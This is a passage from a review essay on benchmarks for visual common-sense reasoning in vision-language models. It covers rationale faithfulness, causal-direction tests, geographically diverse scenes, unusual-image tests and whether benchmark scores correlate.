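The remaining 4.8 points are a rough measure of how much missing knowledge held GPV-2 back. Hiding the answer in a rationale can also hide the knowledge. For example, an invented rationale for the man on the cart, "people use these carts when they have trouble walking," is uninformative without its last word. The placeholder can also help the model, which may only need to find the option that fits the gap. Finally, a rationale may describe what is visible in the image instead of adding knowledge. One of the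 human rationales for a question about orange vehicles at an airport is "There are large planes."

GPV-2 also had problems besides missing knowledge, since it got more than a quarter of the validation questions wrong even with the full rationale. Newer models do much better with the same text. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, report near-perfect accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B when given the human rationales. They don't mention hiding the answers in the rationales, so this may mostly test reading.

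Schwenk and colleagues also used GPT-3, which can't process images, to compare rationales with captions. In multiple choice on the validation set, GPT-3 scored 35.1% with the question alone, 45.4% with a human caption added and 56.7% with a human rationale instead. A caption describes the photograph without regard to the question, while a rationale focuses on what is relevant to the question and may state the answer. When a version of ClipCap wrote the text, GPT-3 scored nearly the same with captions (42.5%) as with rationales (44.0%), which suggests that producing a useful rationale was harder than using one.

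### Do current models' written reasons match the image and the answer?

Today's multimodal models can write their own reasons, which avoids the problem of choosing from a list. But a convincing explanation may have had no part in producing the answer, or may describe things that aren't in the picture.

To study the link between reason and answer, Liang, Rippe and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B answer A-OKVQA's 1,145 validation questions twice, once giving the reason first and once giving the answer first. Without further training, Qwen chose the same option both times on about 91% of questions. Its accuracy was 85.8% with the reason first and 87.1% with the answer first.

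A model's explanations can't be shown to be genuine by finding that its answers stay the same whether it gives its reason before or after answering. The researchers argue that the order should hardly matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning. But the order also wouldn't matter if the reasons had no effect on the answers, and a reason that does guide the answer might well change it when written first. The researchers also report larger effects on the 70 questions labelled hard, but Qwen's 4.3-point difference there amounts to three questions.

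In their airport example, LLaVA, trained on A-OKVQA's rationales, was asked what the orange vehicles are for. It chose the correct option, "air traffic", but explained that the vehicles transport passengers, which supports one of the wrong options. The benchmark still gives the answer full credit.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether explanations mention what matters in the image. The study used an image editor to remove one object from each of 2,841 A-OKVQA items and gave both versions to eight open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. It measured how far the probabilities of the four options moved:

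shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the four probabilities)

For instance, if removing a backpack lowers one option's probability from 70% to 40% and raises another's from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.3. Another model then checked whether either explanation mentioned the backpack. If explanations reflect the evidence behind an answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

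The models' explanations only weakly reflected which objects affected their answers. The correlation between how much removing an object changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned that object averaged 0.30 when models answered first and 0.20 when they reasoned first, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some explanations left out an object whose removal changed the answer a lot, and others mentioned one that made little difference.

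The weak correlation has other causes too. The program that chose the objects didn't consider the question, so many of the objects were probably irrelevant to it. In a manual check of 141 examples, 88% of the edits and their descriptions were correct, as were 92% of the judgements about mentions. The errors in the rest would tend to lower the correlation even for a model with good explanations.

The lower figure for reasoning first is harder to interpret. On a second dataset, the study had the editor redraw each picture without removing anything, then tested one of the eight models on the redrawn pictures. When the model reasoned first, its probabilities still shifted by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. More than half of the reasoning-first shift may thus come from small changes in the picture or chance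 variation in the model's text, which would weaken the correlation. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that reasoning first makes explanations less faithful.

Asking for the explanation afterwards also has a problem, because the model could make up a justification for a choice it reached in some other way. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which rates models' explanations on A-OKVQA and other benchmarks, collects the answer first and then asks the model to explain it. The paper claims that this ensures the explanation reflects the model's own line of thought, but it ensures only that the explanation is about the chosen answer.

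A stronger test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) put a single false statement about the image at the start of ten models' reasoning. Their items covered natural scenes, charts and mathematics, and were not identified as coming from VCR or A-OKVQA. On natural-scene items that the models could solve unaided, they got 94% right after a statement with no content and 50% after a false one. When the evidence was text instead of an image, they recovered from the false statement 86% of the time.

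In this test, the written reasoning affected the models' answers, but the models often failed to check it against the image, even though their attention still covered the image. A reason can therefore support an answer well and still be wrong about what the image shows.

Other studies find the same weakness. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), sampled rationales agreed with the model's decision 98% to 100% of the time, but only 80% to 86% were grounded in the image. According to the paper, training that rewards only the final answer can reinforce any rationale that leads to the correct answer, even if it doesn't fit the image. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, attribute the problem to a different reward. The training they examined encouraged models to include visual evidence in their reasoning but didn't check whether that evidence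 was correct.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate the steps in a model's reasoning that describe an image from those that draw conclusions, and have other models judge whether each description is true. The original model then rewrites the false descriptions. This reduced the share of false descriptions on several benchmarks that depend heavily on perception, while final accuracy stayed about the same. Many of the answers evidently didn't depend on those descriptions being right.

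## Whether the scores carry over to other tests of visual common sense

If VCR and A-OKVQA measure a general ability to combine sight and common sense, models that score well on them should also do well on new questions that require it. Psychologists check intelligence tests this way and call the agreement between two such tests convergent validity.

A model's score on a new test can be misleading. The model may fail because the test also requires another skill, such as close attention to grammar, or pass because both tests contain the same shortcut. The format of the new test therefore matters as much as the score.

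### Reversing cause and effect

According to Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, VCR's design forces models into deeper reasoning. In *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt this for questions about causes, which by their count make up 35% of VCR's validation set. They went through 100 of these questions and judged that a model could answer 46 just by recognising objects and activities. One question is why a person is holding on to a rope, and the right answer is to avoid being washed away. A model can reject the option about train tracks because the still doesn't show any, and the other two because the person isn't tying the rope to anything or climbing over the boat.

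Weng and colleagues made two tests, VCR-Causal and VQA-Causal, on which recognizing what is in the image shouldn't be enough. They took "why" questions from VCR and from VQA, an early set of questions about photographs, and had GPT-4-turbo turn each question and answer into two sentences that differ only in which event is the cause. For a photograph of a woman with an umbrella, one sentence says that the rain caused her to hold it, and the other says that her holding it caused the rain. The model being tested has to choose between them, so guessing scores 50%. VCR-Causal has 3,511 items and VQA-Causal has 1,947. Each item comes in 12 versions with different connecting phrases.

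Models like CLIP choose the sentence that matches the image better. Weng and colleagues asked models that generate text whether each sentence gives the proper causal relationship, and mainly compared the probabilities of "yes". The last two columns of the table show the paper's average VCR-Causal results, one for the seven phrases that put the effect first, such as "is caused by", and the other for the five that put the cause first, such as "lead to".

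| Model | VQA-Causal | VCR-Causal | Effect first | Cause first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, base | 48.9% | 50.7% | 46.1% | 57.1% |
| BLIP, large | 48.7% | 48.0% | 40.3% | 58.7% |
| BLIP-2, matching | 50.8% | 50.0% | 44.8% | 57.2% |
| BLIP-2, feature extractor | 51.5% | 50.8% | 46.2% | 57.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 51.6% | 50.4% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50.7% | 51.7% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| NegCLIP | 50.9% | 51.3% | 53.5% | 48.3% |
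| RobustCLIP | 50.7% | 53.7% | 60.7% | 43.9% |
| FLAVA | 48.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| Vicuna-1.5, text only | 50.9% | 56.0% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.2% | 52.1% | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 58.1% | 57.2% | 65.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.7% | 47.3% | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 42.0% | 43.7% | 50.5% | 34.2% |
| People | 99.2% | 98.2% | | |

Weng and colleagues summarise this as ten of twelve models scoring no more than 52%. But they report results for 14 models, of which ten score at or below 52% on VCR-Causal and twelve on VQA-Causal. Either way, the models score far below people.

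A model can score near 50% without guessing. The larger BLIP model tends to choose the sentence that begins with the cause, whatever the connecting phrase. It is therefore right more than half the time with "lead to" and less than half the time with "is caused by", which roughly cancel out. LLaVA-1.6 tends to choose the sentence that begins with the effect. Always doing so would score 58% (seven phrases out of twelve), slightly more than LLaVA-1.6's 57.2%, the best model score on VCR-Causal.

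Qwen3-VL's 43.7% on 3,511 items is too far below 50% to be chance. Something about the wording seems to make it choose the wrong sentence. Some sentences may be awkward, since the example in the instructions to GPT-4-turbo reads "There is water on the ground is due to it rained." However, two annotators reviewed 200 image-caption pairs from each test and rated over 96% of the captions as fluent and reasonable.

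Weng and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to recognize what was in the pictures. They gave nine of the models the VQA-Causal images with four new captions each, two true and two with a changed object or activity. A model had to rank both true captions above both false ones, which guessing would achieve one time in six. The nine models scored between 72% and 96%, so poor recognition doesn't explain their results on causes. All nine are models that score how well a caption matches an image, so the check doesn't cover LLaVA or Qwen.

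Weng and colleagues blame the training data. They found causal wording in only 0.08% of about 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a large web collection, and in 0.01% of COCO's captions. When they trained NegCLIP on 4,891 "why" questions from VQA, with the reversed sentences as wrong answers, its VCR-Causal score rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. It improved on both effect-first and cause-first phrases, so it hadn't just switched from preferring one order to preferring the other. The explanation is plausible for CLIP and its relatives, which learned language from captions, but less convincing for LLaVA and Qwen, whose language models learned from ordinary text, where words like "because" are common.

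VCR-Causal is also limited as a test of visual common sense because some items don't require the image. For example, people know that umbrellas don't cause rain without seeing the photograph. Weng and colleagues included Vicuna, a text-only model, to show that text alone isn't enough, but it had the second-highest score on VCR-Causal. A stronger language model might solve many of the items without the images. The test therefore measures knowledge of causes and a grasp of the connecting phrases more than cross-modal inference.

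The results still show that success on the older benchmarks doesn't carry over to this format. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the 14 models, scored 89% on A-OKVQA in Lan and colleagues' tests. The 14 don't include leading commercial models, which may do much better.

### Scenes from other parts of the world

Unlike VCR-Causal, GD-VCR (Geo-Diverse VCR) keeps VCR's question format but changes the scenes. In *Broaden the Vision*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to collect stills from Western, East Asian, South Asian and African films and television, favouring occasions that look different from place to place, such as weddings, funerals and festivals. People familiar with each region then wrote questions and correct answers using 17 question patterns from VCR. The team kept a question only if at least two of three other annotators from the region approved it. A program selected the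 distractors from the correct answers in VCR's validation set, using a method similar to Adversarial Matching.

Yin and colleagues trained two vision-language transformers, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, on VCR and tested them on GD-VCR's 886 questions. They also had Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom and the United States answer 40 questions per region.

| Scenes | Questions | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | BERT, text only | People |
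|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR validation set | 26,534 | 70.1% | 69.8% | 53.8% | |
| GD-VCR, Western | 275 | 64.4% | 67.3% | 37.1% | 91.2% |
| GD-VCR, South Asian | 221 | 54.9% | 63.6% | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| GD-VCR, African | 108 | 47.5% | 59.7% | 34.3% | 87.9% |
| GD-VCR, East Asian | 282 | 45.5% | 50.2% | 35.5% | 83.1% |

Both models did 17 to 19 points worse on East Asian scenes than on Western ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. ViLBERT's smaller gaps for South Asia and Africa could be due to chance, given the number of questions. The human scores are too imprecise to rank the regions, but they show that British and American people can answer most of the questions about unfamiliar places.

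VisualBERT's gap between Western and other scenes was 8 to 24 points for subjects such as weddings, religion and festivals, but about one point or less for parties, restaurants and students. A bride in a Western film usually wears white, while a bride in a traditional Chinese wedding often wears red and has a red cloth over her face. A model that has learned about weddings from VCR may not recognise the Chinese ceremony as a wedding.

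To separate seeing from inference, Yin and colleagues added 86 simple questions, such as what someone is wearing. VisualBERT scored 9 points lower on these for African scenes than for Western ones. On inference questions about the same images, it scored 26 points lower. For East Asian scenes, the gaps were 6 and 16 points. This suggests that the model often recognised what was in the picture but lacked the local knowledge to interpret it, though the evidence is weak because there were only 16 to 26 simple questions per region.

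VCR thus tests common sense specific to one part of the world. *GD-COMET* (2023), which describes a later model tested on GD-VCR, notes that VCR uses only Western films, mostly North American ones. A high VCR score is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret a festival in Kenya. However, both models in the table date from 2019, and newer models were trained on far more varied images, so the gaps may now be smaller.

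Text-only BERT falls from 53.8% on VCR to 37.1% on GD-VCR's Western scenes, so the wording of the new questions provides much weaker clues to the answer. The two models that also use images lose only 3 to 6 points. Most of what they learned from VCR therefore carried over to new questions about similar films, even with weaker clues in the text. They may still have used a visual shortcut, such as ruling out wrong answers that mention things missing from the still.

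### Unusual scenes

In an ordinary photograph, the answer common sense suggests is usually the one the image shows. Several recent tests separate the two by showing something unexpected. ContraSense, the benchmark in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, has 4,698 questions about AI-generated scenes such as a black banana, a boat in a bathroom or a cat towering over a city. Each image has six questions, about things like colour, number and what is strange about the scene. A comparison set uses ordinary scenes generated in much the same way.

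On the strange scenes, GPT-4.1 scored 60%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54%, and people scored 96%. On the ordinary scenes, GPT-4.1 scored 86% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 92%. Under the paper's formula, a model gets credit for an image only if it answers all six questions correctly, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per question. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4.1's scores would correspond to answering about 92% of individual questions correctly on the strange scenes and 98% on the ordinary ones.

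The ordinary scenes are also a poor test of vision, since models still averaged over 95% on their common-sense questions when random noise replaced the pictures. The drop on strange scenes shows that models do worse when they can't rely on what is usual. But a model does well on ContraSense by setting its expectations aside, which is almost the opposite of using them to go beyond the picture, as VCR requires, so it could be good at one and bad at the other.

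*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) tests both abilities with 3,049 items in which the image contradicts general knowledge. The model answers each question twice, once from the picture and once from general knowledge, and gets credit only if both answers are right. For a picture of a blue banana (an invented example), the correct answers would be blue for the banana shown and yellow for bananas in general. Some items need only perception, while others also require reasoning about number, size or weight.

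The test closest to VCR's "why" questions is *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which pairs each of 1,015 real photographs with an outcome that the model must explain in its own words. In 515 of them, the picture is odd and the outcome ordinary. For example, a banana is covered in black spots, yet somebody enjoyed the banana bread, because overripe bananas are good for baking. In the other 500, the picture is ordinary and the outcome odd. For example, a backpack lies on a bench and its owner is arrested, and one human explanation is that somebody hid drugs in it. The banana example requires both the image and everyday knowledge, while the backpack example mostly requires invention, since nothing in the picture points to drugs. The test judges explanations by comparing them with reference explanations, so its results aren't directly comparable with accuracy on VCR.

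Controlled pairs, like those in VQAv2, are another way to stop a model from relying on what is likely. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) describes tests that combine two images with two captions, such as a person on a horse and a person under a horse. They control for expectations better than a single strange picture does, but asking who is on top of whom tests spatial relations rather than visual common sense.

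### Failures of seeing and failures of inference

Most of the tests above used older or smaller models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved the original.

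Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that it would be right on four tries at each of a family's four questions, or 16 answers in a row. If a model is right on *c* of its six tries at one question, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. A model that gets 23 of 24 answers right (96%) receives only a third of the credit for that family.

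| Model | One try | Consistent | Consistent: reasoning and language | Consistent: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |

These five models average 86% on the strict measure. A-OKVQA's usual score, from one answer per question, would hide this kind of inconsistency.

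Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these causes. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, matched its classifications in 84% of cases and put the share of perception errors at 72%.

More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistent score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision. People did best on the vision questions, which were the models' weakest category.

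A wrong answer about a picture may have nothing to do with common sense. If a model misjudges which way a man is pointing, it will get the diner question wrong however much it knows about restaurants. The remaining errors of strong models on A-OKVQA could also be errors in perception, and a single accuracy figure can't separate these from errors in inference.

However, the 73% partly reflects the mix of questions, so it doesn't show that inference is solved. More than half of the questions include an image, and many of those involve counting, colours or directions. Only four of the 136 families test common sense and physical reasoning, and two test causes. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Some errors also came from expectations. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

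### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

A more direct check would test many models to see whether those that do well on VCR or A-OKVQA also do well on other tests. Published comparisons of this kind often leave out both benchmarks. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) compares its own test, VisFactor, with 13 others and finds correlations of 0.81 with MMMU-Pro and 0.93 with VisualPuzzles, but names neither VCR nor A-OKVQA among the 13. Even a high correlation can be hard to interpret, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

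In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem for a set of tests that included A-OKVQA but not VCR. They trained four models from 2023 on each of 23 tasks separately and measured how the training changed the results on 29 tests. Tests that draw on the same skill should improve or worsen together, so after removing the effect of one general factor, they looked for smaller groups of tests whose results still changed together.

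The tests tended to group by answer format, with free-answer versions separate from multiple-choice versions even when the questions came from the same source. Within each format, A-OKVQA grouped with OK-VQA, the older set that mostly requires looking up facts. This is some evidence that A-OKVQA measures a skill that other tests share, but that skill looks more like using knowledge about pictures than like common sense in particular.

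Training on A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions improved scores on other tests about as much as training on VQAv2, which is 24 times larger. Part of the benefit may come from similar answer lengths. Tiong and colleagues found that training carried over best between tasks with answers of similar length, and many of the tests have one-word answers.

In the direct-answer comparison of six models on A-OKVQA by Schwenk and colleagues, GPV-2 scored highest, yet for each of the other five models, it missed between 26% and 29% of the questions that model answered correctly. If A-OKVQA measured a single ability, a stronger model should get nearly everything right that a weaker one does, although exact matching probably accounts for some of these misses.
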